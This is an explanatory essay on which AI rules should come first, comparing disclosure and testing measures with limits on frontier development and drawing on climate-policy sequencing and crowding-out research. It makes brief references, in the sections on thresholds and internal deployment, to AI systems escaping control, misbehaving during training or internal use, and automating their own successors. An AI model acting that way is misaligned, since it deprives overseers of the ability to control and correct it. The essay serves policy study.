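# Which AI Rules Should Come First: Widely Accepted Measures or Limits on Development

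## What measures are there, and what makes some easier to adopt than others?

AI policy consists of the laws, government orders and company commitments that govern how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with particular harms, such as faked election videos or biased hiring software. A smaller and more contested part deals with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Governments can start with rules for these companies that few people oppose, such as a duty to disclose test results, or they can try early to limit how fast the models improve. The order matters because an existing rule can make a stricter one easier or harder to adopt.

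A transparency measure requires a company to disclose safety plans, test results or incidents, but gives no one the power to stop what the company is doing. A deployment limit restricts the release or use of a finished model. A development restriction applies earlier, to the training of more capable models or the research that makes them more capable.

### From chip to user

Frontier models are trained on chips that very few companies make. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, put Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 percent and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of advanced chip production at about 90 percent. Only ASML supplies the most advanced lithography machines that the leading factories use. A developer uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to train a model for weeks or months on text, images and other data, according to the *International AI Safety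 Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts. Further training then shapes the model's behaviour on particular tasks. The result is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The company's staff can use the model before customers do. Customers reach it over the internet or, if the company publishes the weights, download it and run it themselves.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but running it costs far less. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. This difference is why so many proposals target training.

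Suppose an American company plans a model called Heron. The first measure to affect the company would be chip tracking. Governments could keep a register of who holds large numbers of AI chips, or require chips that report their own location, which Barnett recommends. Chip tracking is an option-preserving measure, meaning that it restricts very little now and keeps a later restriction possible. For now, the company would just have to fill in some forms. Export controls restrict more, but the burden falls mostly on foreign companies. They ban the sale of advanced chips to certain countries or require a license for it, so a rival abroad gets fewer chips while Heron goes ahead.

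Another measure is a training compute threshold, an amount of computation in a training run above which a rule applies. Its effect depends on the rule. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models above a threshold undergo mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Barnett describes a threshold above which nobody may train a model at all. If Heron were above the threshold, Amodei's rule would require it to be tested, while Barnett's would prohibit training it.

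Either number would become outdated, because the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year, according to estimates Barnett cites. After two years, a developer could match a run at the threshold with 1/9 of the computation on the low estimate, or 1/3,600 on the high one. A ceiling meant to last more than a few months would therefore probably also need limits on research that raises general capabilities or lets a developer spread one training run over many small sites. To enforce those limits, inspectors would have to keep track of researchers, perhaps through regular interviews, which is much harder than counting chips.

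Heron is now trained, and the engineers start using it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how this differs from a public launch. Staff often work with versions that comply with any request, and the model may have write access to code or permission to launch training runs. Outsiders know only what the company chooses to tell them. Incident reporting rules cover part of this stage. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both laws address internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would not be enforced until a company released its system externally. Kwon and Casper read the EU's AI Act as covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats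 the question as open.

A limit on how much Heron may help build its successor is a development restriction, even though Heron itself is finished. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed "speed limits" of this sort to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build the next generation of AI systems.

Third-party tests usually come shortly before launch. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside testers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The evaluation group METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a test before launch does nothing about a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like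 access to the company, would address both complaints, at least in principle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to hosting them whether or not competitors did. They can see and report a great deal, but they cannot stop anything unless another rule makes their findings binding.

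Release approval would provide that force. Amodei models it on the Federal Aviation Administration. If Heron fails its tests, the government can block its release, or reverse one that has already happened. Reversal works only while Heron runs on the company's own servers, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

Use bans forbid particular uses of Heron but leave it on the market. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, more than half of US states ban deceptive AI-made campaign media or require a disclaimer on it, and federal courts have blocked Hawaii's and California's versions on free-speech grounds. Liability applies after harm has occurred. If someone follows Heron's mistaken medical advice, falls ill and sues, a court has to decide who could have prevented the injury most cheaply: the developer, the firm that built the health app, the platform that carried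 the advice, or the patient.

### Who pays, who notices, and what governments can undo

| Measure | Who bears the cost | Who notices it | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Chip makers, data-centre owners | Hardly anyone outside the industry | Yes, easily |
| Export controls | Chip sellers, developers in the countries cut off | Chip companies and foreign governments, at once | Yes, but a rival chip industry that grew up in response remains |
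| Compute ceiling | Frontier developers, investors, would-be users | Companies at once; the public less, since few people miss a model that never existed | Yes, though not the delay |
| Research limits | Researchers and developers | Mostly the researchers | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Developers, in staff time and reputation | Few people, until a bad incident | Yes, easily |
| Third-party tests | Developers, in fees and delay | Developers; customers if a launch slips | Yes, easily |
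| Embedded evaluators | Developers, in confidentiality | Company staff | Yes; under a voluntary scheme the company can end it |
| Release approval | Developers and waiting customers | Many people, above all if the model is on sale elsewhere | A refusal, yes; an approval of downloadable weights, no |
| Use bans | Users and app makers | Anyone who loses a use they already had | Yes |
| Liability | Victims first, then whoever the court holds responsible | The parties to each case, and insurers | The rule, yes; the injury, often not |

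The easiest measures to adopt place a small burden on a few large companies and can be dropped by a later government without much trouble. Incident reporting fits this description almost perfectly. A measure such as a compute ceiling can be politically difficult even if voters never notice the burden, because the five or six companies that bear it do notice and can afford lobbyists. Bans on particular uses of AI instead spread the burden thinly over many people, who may never organise but do know what they have lost.

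The timing of a measure's costs also affects how easy it is to adopt. Rules that aim to prevent harm impose costs on the developer first, and developers typically pass them on to customers, as Curl and Rozenshtein note. With liability, the victim bears the loss until a slow and uncertain legal process ends, and people with small injuries or no lawyer may never recover it. Liability therefore looks inexpensive to legislators, because nobody can identify the future victims.

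AI rules can be easier to undo than the developments they are meant to control. Barnett grades a list of developments by how hard governments would find them to reverse. By these grades, which are judgments rather than measurements, it would be difficult to reverse the spread of untracked chips, and almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress or the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. President Biden's 2023 executive order required the owners of large computing clusters to report their location and capacity, but President Trump repealed it with a single signature in January 2025. Finding chips that have moved since then could take years.

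### Earlier measures cover more and discriminate less

A limit that stops Heron's training prevents every harm Heron could do, including harms from internal use, theft of the weights, and uses no legislator thought of. A use ban covers only the uses on its list, and only the people a court can reach. For foreign or anonymous actors, Curl and Rozenshtein see more promise in controlling chips and data centres, which a government can do even if it cannot find the user.

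Restrictions on chips are blunt because they hold back medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons work, which uses the same chips. A model that can discuss virology in detail might help someone make a weapon or a vaccine, and chipmakers can't tell which. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore recommend strengthening defences where possible over restricting capabilities. They also cite a stronger claim by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that safety is a property of the setting in which people use a model, not of the model itself.

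That argument is persuasive for a deepfake or a phishing email. It is weaker for Heron working on its own successor, because the developer and the user are the same company and there is nobody downstream to regulate. Barnett adds that containing a dangerous model after training could mean monitoring even small clusters of chips, which may be prohibitively difficult. So whether early restrictions are justified despite their bluntness depends on the harm, and people who disagree about them often have different harms in mind.

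### Where development ends and deployment begins

A ban on releasing Heron is formally a limit on deployment, but it also discourages development, because a company that cannot sell Heron has less reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars building it and less revenue for later projects. It is hard to say how much. Kwon and Casper point out that companies have strong incentives to keep their most capable systems for internal use, where they can automate scarce expertise, including AI research. A release ban might badly hurt a developer that depends on subscriptions but have much less effect on one with other income and a long research agenda. The public would also know less about either developer.

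Some rules that formally limit use would in practice also limit what a model can do, which further blurs the boundary between limits on use and limits on development. One example would be a cap on how much computation a customer may use for one question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains have come increasingly from further training after the main run and from extra computation at the time of use.

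People often confuse two kinds of development restriction, slowdowns and pauses. A slowdown is a reduced rate of capability growth, which some companies call "pacing". A pause is a temporary stop to some or all frontier training. Both can cause the same delay. A year at half speed leaves models six months behind, and so does a six-month pause if nothing improves in the meantime. If research continues during the pause, developers can make up part of the delay when training resumes. The politics differ, however, because under a slowdown companies keep training and customers keep getting new models. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting training, and in November called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great and that safe development is possible.

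To enforce either a slowdown or a halt in AI development with high assurance, a government must be able to see who is training what, and Barnett concludes that the two require largely the same infrastructure. So although a slowdown is easier to promote, it is not much easier to enforce unless governments accept weaker checks.

### Measuring feasibility and backlash

Political feasibility is the chance that a government can adopt a measure and keep it, given who supports and opposes it. It is separate from whether the measure is a good idea, and it changes with time and place.

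Votes are the most direct evidence of how easily a measure can be adopted. State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, or roughly one in eight, by Curl and Rozenshtein's count. That count combines deepfake laws with rules for frontier developers, so it is little help in judging any one type of measure. Lobbying records show how strongly companies feel about a bill, but companies spend little fighting one that is going to fail anyway.

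Polls can record the views of people who do not lobby. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of people in seven countries, who rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7 and then chose between alternative regulatory designs. Respondents favoured safety over innovation, governmental over private authority, and international over national rules. These choices are more informative than the agreement score, because people can agree that AI requires regulation without accepting any trade-off or supporting a particular measure. Even the choices do not show whether anyone would change their vote over these preferences.

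Backlash is opposition that a measure provokes and that weakens the measure, repeals it or makes later ones harder to adopt. The concept comes largely from research on policies outside AI. *Backlash to Climate Policy* (Patterson, 2023) describes it as an abrupt and forceful reaction by a significant number of actors who want to reverse a policy, often by means that break with established procedure. On the podcast Trending Globally, the political scientist Eric Patashnik defined it more loosely, as widely noticed resistance among organised groups, voters or the general public. *Reactions to policy action* (Patterson, Anisimova and colleagues, 2025) counts both a policy's targets, such as the regulated industry, and wider audiences as possible sources of backlash.

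Under any of these definitions, routine lobbying against a bill is not yet backlash. A repeal does not prove backlash either, because new presidents cancel many of their predecessors' orders, popular or not. Better evidence would be a rise in opposition after adoption, shown by polls, new lobbying groups or repeated attempts to amend or delay the law. Colorado enacted its law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024 and later postponed it to June 2026 at the earliest. The postponement alone is not enough to call this backlash without evidence that the law created new opponents or mobilised old ones.

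## How do mild policies make stricter ones possible, and when do they block them?

Supporters of policy sequencing hope that a mild AI law, such as a duty to report incidents, will make a stricter one easier to adopt later. But legislators who pass the mild law may feel that they have dealt with the problem. Researchers have studied both outcomes mainly in climate policy, where the obvious strict measure to aim for is a carbon price, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists generally consider it the cheapest way to cut emissions, but voters can see what it costs them and often reject it. Governments have therefore mostly started with technical standards and with subsidies for wind and solar power.

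### Four barriers to a strict policy

Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, explain how such a start can lead to stricter policy. They identify four barriers that limit how strict a policy can be at any time: cost, opposition from those who would lose, weak institutions, and free riding by other places. An earlier policy can lower the most limiting barrier, so that the next policy can go further before it meets another. The same eight researchers had studied Germany and California in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017).

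Costs fell most visibly in solar power, which in Germany needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour in 2000. The government guaranteed producers a fixed price for years ahead, which gave manufacturers a protected market in which to improve the technology. Wind and solar eventually came close to fossil fuels in price, although by then the world market was driving most of the reduction. Germany and California both began the 2000s with a target of 20 percent renewable electricity by 2020. By the end of the decade, Germany had raised its target to 30 percent and California to 33 percent, and in 2015 California added a target of 50 percent by 2030.

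Opposition to strict climate rules is hard to overcome because they impose large costs on a few well-organised companies, while the benefits go to people all over the world, many not yet born. Germany's subsidies created a lasting political force on the other side by supporting new manufacturers and investors outside the big utilities. The government also bought off opponents by reducing or waiving their surcharge for renewables. By 2016 this applied to more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity. In 2010 California's renewable energy industry helped to defend the state's greenhouse gas rules against a ballot initiative that would in effect have repealed them.

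Governments need institutions whose staff understand complicated policies well enough to run them. Germany founded its environment ministry in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, mainly to look after nuclear safety. The ministry's staff learned about energy policy by administering a small renewable electricity law from 1991, and used that experience to design the much larger law of 2000. California put climate policy under its Air Resources Board, which already had decades of experience regulating air pollution.

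Free riding is still a problem because a state that acts alone pays the full cost, shares the benefit with everyone, and may lose factories to places with weaker rules. California has partly avoided this problem through an unusual federal law that lets it request permission to set stricter vehicle standards and lets other states copy them. The federal government has repeatedly tightened its own standards in response.

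These histories fit the theory, but Pahle and colleagues chose two of the most advanced jurisdictions in the world, and their comparison leaves out countries where subsidies led to nothing stricter. Proving that sequencing worked would require showing that a barrier existed, that the earlier policy lowered it, and that the stricter policy followed for that reason. Pahle and colleagues concede that this is very hard.

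### Allies who later become opponents

Eric Biber, one of the eight, argued in Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* that the first climate policies should aim above all to build interest groups. He favours subsidies for a few sectors, because money spread thinly will not produce investments large enough to change what companies want from government. Once a company has built a wind farm or a battery factory, it has a reason to lobby for policies that protect the investment. Its success then makes more ambitious policy possible, which helps the industry grow further. The political scientist Nina Kelsey calls this a "green spiral".

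Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, find the same pattern in California and the European Union and consider it politically effective. They also warn of excess rent capture and lock-in. A rent is a payment beyond what a company needs to make an investment worthwhile. Suppose a solar developer would build at €80 per megawatt-hour, but the government pays €120. The extra €40 does nothing for the climate, but it gives the developer a good reason to lobby to keep the subsidy.

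Lock-in occurs when those who benefit from an early policy keep a better one from replacing it. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy coalition opposed a stricter carbon price that would have replaced its subsidies. They raise a similar worry about natural gas in North America, which has reduced emissions by displacing coal but may leave behind plant owners who oppose deeper cuts. Powerful supporters who protect a policy from repeal may therefore also prevent its improvement.

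### Tests in the European Union and Switzerland

In *Starting low, reaching high?*, Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020) tested the theory on two EU policies. They reconstructed each policy's history from documents and interviews with 19 experts, and examined which barriers had fallen at each reform and why.

The EU's Emissions Trading System requires companies to hold a permit for each tonne they emit. When it began in 2005, national governments set their own caps and almost all permits were free. Later reforms introduced a single EU cap that fell by 1.74 percent a year from 2013 and by 2.2 percent from 2021, and extended the system to more gases, industries and countries. The weak start seems to have helped make these stricter rules possible. Low permit prices contradicted opponents' alarming forecasts and made it obvious that the system needed repair. National governments had so disliked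 negotiating permits with their own industries that they were glad to hand the job to the EU. Free permits also kept companies busy asking for more of them, when they might otherwise have opposed the whole system.

The Renewable Energy Directive's target for renewables rose to 20 percent of all energy by 2020 and then to 32 percent by 2030, but the 2018 version dropped the binding target for each country. National subsidies had made renewable technology cheaper but had often overpaid investors. When costs soared, Spain and later the Czech Republic, Italy and Bulgaria abruptly cut their subsidies, and some of the cuts hurt the finances of existing installations. In seven interviews, experts linked this experience to governments' reluctance to accept stricter European rules.

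The study supports part of the argument about interest groups. Renewable energy subsidies helped carbon pricing by lowering costs and giving power companies a new business. But supporters of renewables did not back emissions trading when it began, because they saw it as a threat to their subsidies. Seven interviewees told Leipprand and colleagues about a strong rivalry between the two camps, which began to cooperate only recently. The evidence has limits, since the researchers expected to find sequencing in these two policies, many of the interviewees were German, and several had worked on the policies themselves. Still, one practical difference between the policies is that the EU could tighten emissions trading by changing a number in an existing law, without having to turn one kind of policy into another.

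Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, surveyed 1,511 Swiss voters in the days around the 13 June 2021 referendum on a revised climate law. Each voter rated four pairs of climate packages in a conjoint experiment, which varies the packages' features at random to measure how much each feature matters. The packages included carbon taxes of up to 240 francs per tonne on fuel, heating and food. The researchers also asked voters whether existing policies that reward climate-friendly behaviour had influenced them personally.

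Among voters who said earlier policies had not influenced them, average support on a five-point scale fell from 3.04 with no petrol tax to 2.66 with the highest tax, 0.56 francs per litre. Among those who reported some influence, support barely changed, from 3.16 to 3.09. The difference was largest on the right. Right-wing voters who said earlier policies had influenced them rated the packages about 3.6 or 3.7, compared with 2 to 2.3 among those who said they had not.

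Montfort and colleagues randomised the tax packages but not people's experience of earlier policies, so they treat the result as a correlation. They argue that if existing sympathy for climate policy explained the result, the effect should have been strongest on the left. This argument makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because right-wing voters who credit climate policy with changing their behaviour may have been unusual to begin with.

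A less subjective measure, the density of charging stations for electric cars, gave weaker results. Charger density made no difference to support for the packages as a whole. As the petrol tax rose, support fell from 3.16 to 2.86 in municipalities without chargers, but only from 2.94 to 2.89 in those with about 2.6 per square kilometre. So people with chargers nearby were less sensitive to the tax, but at the highest tax their support was about the same as that of people without chargers nearby.

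In the actual referendum, 51.6 percent voted against the strict law, despite years of earlier benefits. The government went back to subsidies, and in June 2023 a milder climate law based on them passed with 59.1 percent of the vote.

### When the mild measure replaces the strict one

Crowding out happens when support for a strong measure falls because a weaker one is available or already in place. In six experiments published in 2019, people imagined they were policymakers and decided whether to adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could also adopt a "nudge" that enrolled households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out. In the later experiments, some people decided whether to adopt the nudge before they decided on the tax.

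| Who took part, and what they considered | Support for the tax alone or first | Support with the nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| 800 people online, tax described neutrally | 72% | 63% |
| The same survey, tax described as costly | 46% | 38% |
| New online sample, costly tax, green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| The same survey, nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |
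| New online sample, tax first or nudge first | 61% | 43% |
| Graduates of a public policy school, tax first or nudge first | 76% | 59% |

The two differences in the 800-person survey could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is consistent. A pension nudge did not affect support for a carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The graduates were no more resistant to crowding out than the online samples, although more than half of them had worked in jobs that influenced public policy. Crowding out also ran in only one direction, since people who considered the tax first were just as willing to adopt the nudge afterwards.

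The most likely explanation is that the nudge gave people hope of solving the problem without paying for it. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 60 percent among people who considered the nudge first, but 72 percent among those who also learned how little the nudge would achieve, and they liked the nudge no less. Mentioning that the tax revenue could reduce other taxes worked equally well. A government that wants to keep a stricter rule possible can therefore be frank about how little its first measure will achieve. It can also put both measures in one package. When 2,034 Swiss citizens chose between policies on vehicle emissions, they were more favourable to packages that included supporting measures.

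Later researchers have reported crowding out in other settings, in a 2021 study of incentives for household recycling and a 2022 study of appeals to save energy. The citation index Exaly lists both, and their titles state the finding.

The tax experiments lasted only a few minutes and involved hypothetical decisions, so they could not test the processes that sequencing theory relies on, such as industries growing, technologies becoming cheaper and agencies gaining experience. They do show what people may think when a mild law is on the table, before its later benefits arrive. How much a fall in support matters also depends on how much support is left. A drop from 70 to 55 percent still leaves a majority, but a tax with 26 percent support will probably fail.

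Voluntary commitments by companies can have a similar effect. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. All three groups became less inclined to seek strict regulation when they learned of fairly modest voluntary programmes, especially if every company in the industry had joined. In a working paper of the same title, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported the effect only where nearly all companies took part. For activists, how many companies joined mattered more than how much the companies promised to do.

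Malhotra told Stanford GSB (2019) that firms may regulate themselves to signal that strict rules are unnecessary. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models a firm that restrains itself to preempt regulation, while activists boycott it to make regulation more likely. On this evidence, Anthropic's decision to host embedded evaluators would do little by itself to reduce demand for a law, though the same promise from every frontier developer might reduce it considerably.

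Corporate action may not always reduce support for a law. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, contrast the idea that it makes a law seem unnecessary with the idea that it increases support for one. The second idea is also plausible, because an industry can't easily call a practice impossible when it already follows that practice.

### A model with four probabilities

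To compare sequencing with crowding out in a simple model, suppose a government can attempt one rule now, and can attempt the strict rule later if it does not yet have it. Let *p* be the chance that the strict rule passes now and *q* the chance that the mild one does. Let *r* be the chance that the strict rule passes later if the mild one is in place, and *s* the chance if it is not.

If the government tries the strict rule now, its chance of eventually having one is *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*. If it tries the mild rule first, the chance is *qr* + (1 − *q*)*s*. The mild rule is the better opening when

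*q*(*r* − *s*) > *p*(1 − *s*).

The left side is how much the mild rule improves the later attempt, multiplied by the chance of getting the mild rule. The right side is the chance that the strict rule passes now but would have failed later.

With the invented values *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.7, *s* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.4, the left side is 0.14 and the right side is 0.08, so the mild rule should come first. Starting with it gives a 34 percent chance of a strict rule, against 28 percent for an immediate attempt. If *r* is only 0.25, the left side falls to 0.035 and the mild-first chance to 23.5 percent, so the immediate attempt is better. The mild rule should come first only if *r* is above about 0.31, so a small increase over *s* is not enough, even though the mild rule is seven times as likely to pass.

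If crowding out occurs, *r* is lower than *s*. If *r* were 0.1, starting with the mild rule would give a 13 percent chance of a strict one, lower than the 20 percent chance from attempting nothing now.

The model assumes that a failed attempt does no damage. If failure provoked a backlash that cut *s* to 0.1, trying the strict rule immediately would succeed only 19 percent of the time, and starting with the mild rule would be better even with *r* at 0.25. But a government might be able to try the mild rule soon after failing with the strict one, as Switzerland did. If the failure did no damage, the original numbers would give 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.34, or about 41 percent, which is better than either of the other plans. The model also leaves out any good the mild rule does by itself, and treats a strict rule in ten years as equal to one next year, which would be wrong if there were a deadline.

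### Who would gain from AI disclosure or testing?

A solar manufacturer gains from a carbon price because the price makes coal power more expensive. Companies that would gain in this way from limits on AI development are harder to find. Disclosure and testing rules include no subsidies, and most of the companies they affect only bear costs.

The closest equivalent to the solar manufacturers would be firms that test AI models. A testing law would create a market for them, and they would have reason to lobby for more tests and for giving the results legal force. But they would lose business if companies developed fewer new models, so they might support release approval and oppose a compute ceiling, much as German renewable energy companies reportedly opposed a carbon price that would replace their subsidies. Insurers and security companies could also gain from better information about AI risks,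 though neither obviously needs AI training to slow down.

Large developers could also benefit from a testing law. A company that already tests its models has an interest in making its rivals pay for the same tests, which smaller rivals would find harder to afford. This AI version of rent capture could lead large developers to keep defending the law without making them any more willing to accept a limit on their own training.

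The example of falling solar costs applies only partly to AI. Cheap solar power gave customers a substitute for coal, but an incident report does not give anyone a substitute for a more capable model, so going without one would be as great a loss as before. Governments could, however, make enforcement cheaper by paying for better tests, or for chips that report their location, as they once paid for expensive solar panels. Compliance with a later limit on training would then be easier to check, even if companies disliked the limit just as much.

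Of the arguments from climate policy, the one about institutions applies best to AI. When EU emissions trading began, governments lacked data on individual companies' emissions, and they built up the data and expertise during the pilot phase. An agency that receives test results and incident reports could likewise learn which companies are training which models, and hire people who can interpret the information. This depends on how legislators write the law. The government would learn much less from a law that requires companies to post a safety plan on their websites than from one that requires them to answer an official's questions.

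American states might also put pressure on Congress by adopting different AI laws, since companies dislike following many sets of rules. In the vehicle case, federal law left room for California to be stricter, but Congress could preempt state AI laws, replacing the strictest ones with a weaker national law.

Public gratitude is unlikely to play much part, because the Swiss results concern policies that people thought had affected their own lives, and few people will notice an incident reporting law. For the same reason, such a law may not reduce the public's support for stricter rules by much. But officials and activists, who would have to press for the next law, will notice it, and Malhotra and colleagues found that modest voluntary programmes weakened the demands of both groups.

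## Should widely accepted measures come first, or limits on development?

In climate policy, a mild first law has sometimes built support for a strict one and sometimes weakened it. Another worry with AI is that a strict law might pass too late to work. A ban on training a dangerous model achieves little once someone has trained it and copied the weights. People who take this worry seriously tend to want limits on development now. Others would begin with disclosure and add binding rules when the risks are clear, or use the time to build governments' ability to act. Still others see no good case for new restrictions.

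### Disclosure first, binding rules when the risks are clear

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei explains why Anthropic supported disclosure laws in 2025 and why it now wants more. In 2023 and 2024, the company thought AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A binding law written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and later SB 315 in Illinois. Legislators could then use what companies disclosed to write narrower binding rules.

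Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, and that by the time the effects are apparent, the technology is often too deeply embedded to control easily. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. For example, a city could have restricted cars easily in 1910, but officials didn't know that cars would cause smog. By 1960 they knew, but restricting cars had become harder because many residents lived in suburbs they could reach only by car.

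Disclosure helps with the first half of the dilemma but not much with the second. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, divides the ability to control a risk into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A disclosure law may improve officials' technical competence, but it gives them no legal authority to stop anything.

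Amodei's evidence that early rules miss their target comes from Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety commitments. If a company writes a fixed list of requirements for future models, he says, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. The 95 percent looks like a figure of speech, but it draws on real experience. A law is also harder to rewrite than a company's own policy. For the same reason, Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed.

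By June 2026 he thought disclosure alone was no longer enough. The main reason was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was so good at finding security flaws in software that it posed a risk to banks and infrastructure. He therefore proposed mandatory tests and a government power to block release, limited to four risks and with protections against political favouritism. Governments may need harsher measures if AI systems come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aeroplanes, but for now, he writes, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

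Critics can object that policymakers have already waited too long for clear risks, and parts of the essay support this objection. Amodei says policymakers' early actions are at least a year behind the technology. He also says Congress can take several years to act, and that one or two more years of current trends would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If he is right about both, a government that starts work on a harsher law only when the need is clear will probably finish too late.

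He replies that nothing stricter was available earlier, because most policymakers and companies saw AI as a fairly ordinary technology. He also thinks politics can now move faster than usual, since the risks are visible and the public is angry. That is a decent reason to expect a testing law soon, but a weaker reason to expect the next law in time, because it relies on each danger becoming visible before it becomes severe. Loss of control might not become visible that early, although cyber risk did.

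Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposal would lead to accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Part of the answer is that the tests would apply only above a compute threshold, so most startups would never face them. The threshold would exempt a small company that builds apps, but not one about to catch up with Anthropic, which is the kind of competitor an incumbent would most like to delay.

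A more practical problem is that the testers barely exist. Eight days before Anthropic published its framework, OpenAI proposed a scheme in which the evaluator could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that most of what OpenAI's scheme needed to work had yet to be built, much of it by policymakers. Anthropic's scheme would need at least as much, because a government that blocks a product must be able to defend its test results in court.

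### Building the ability to act

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would have governments start building now. Christoph Winter founded the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation where Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow. They advise governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while preparing to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Their case rests on four assumptions:

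- AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to manage it.
- Its military uses will make some government oversight inevitable.
- Building the institutions for that oversight will take years.

"Radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited money on preparation, because even a 5 percent chance of improving such a transition would justify wasting the money the other 95 percent of the time.

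Many of Winter and Bullock's proposals would give the government more information. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required about five companies to send the Commerce Department one email every few months covering subjects such as safety test results and security measures. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock would bring back something similar and add audits later. They would also protect any employee who tells the government about a serious danger, since SB 53's new protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. They also want faster hiring of experts, better security for model weights, and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, which gets roughly a tenth as much as its British counterpart.

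They also want agencies, not legislatures, to define which models a rule covers. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1, one of the best reasoning models of the time. An agency could have revised its definition fairly quickly, but California's legislature would have had to pass another bill.

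Barnett also recommends measures that would keep later restrictions possible. While Winter and Bullock mostly want officials to know enough to act well, he wants to keep chips, factories and research in a condition where restrictions would still work. Besides chips that report their location, he recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. He would use export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep production in few places, and fund research into monitoring that can distinguish training from ordinary use. Governments would also require companies to report their models' capabilities, perhaps with resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. The United States and China could begin by telling each other where their major AI data centres are.

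Without Barnett's measures, a government with expert staff might fully understand the danger but be unable to find the chips. But some of his measures would impose more than a trivial burden. A university that wants its own cluster would have to rent one, and equipment makers would lose foreign customers. Winter and Bullock claim that preparation places only negligible burdens on industry, which is true of most of the measures on their own list but not of all of Barnett's.

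Libertarians object that a government with more power to regulate will use it too early or unwisely. Winter and Bullock reply that expert staff and whistleblower protections are hard to abuse, and that elected officials should supervise the agencies. They deliberately left emergency powers off their list. In their view, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows officials using powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish an American company over a contract negotiation. In a July article, Bullock (2026) added that companies may prefer a competent regulator if public demand for rules surges. These replies are less convincing for chip tracking, because a register of every large cluster would greatly help a government that wanted to punish a particular company.

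People who want strict limits object that preparation is not enough. Winter and Bullock think such limits would be bad policy, partly because research would continue in authoritarian states and partly because advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. But they argue that even people who favor strict limits should support preparation. They say a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so its supporters lose nothing by accepting more achievable measures in the meantime.

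That would be true if mild measures never crowded out strict ones. To prevent such crowding out, advocates of preparation may have to keep saying that a chip register does not make anyone safe by itself, which could make the register harder to promote.

### Restricting development before losses become permanent

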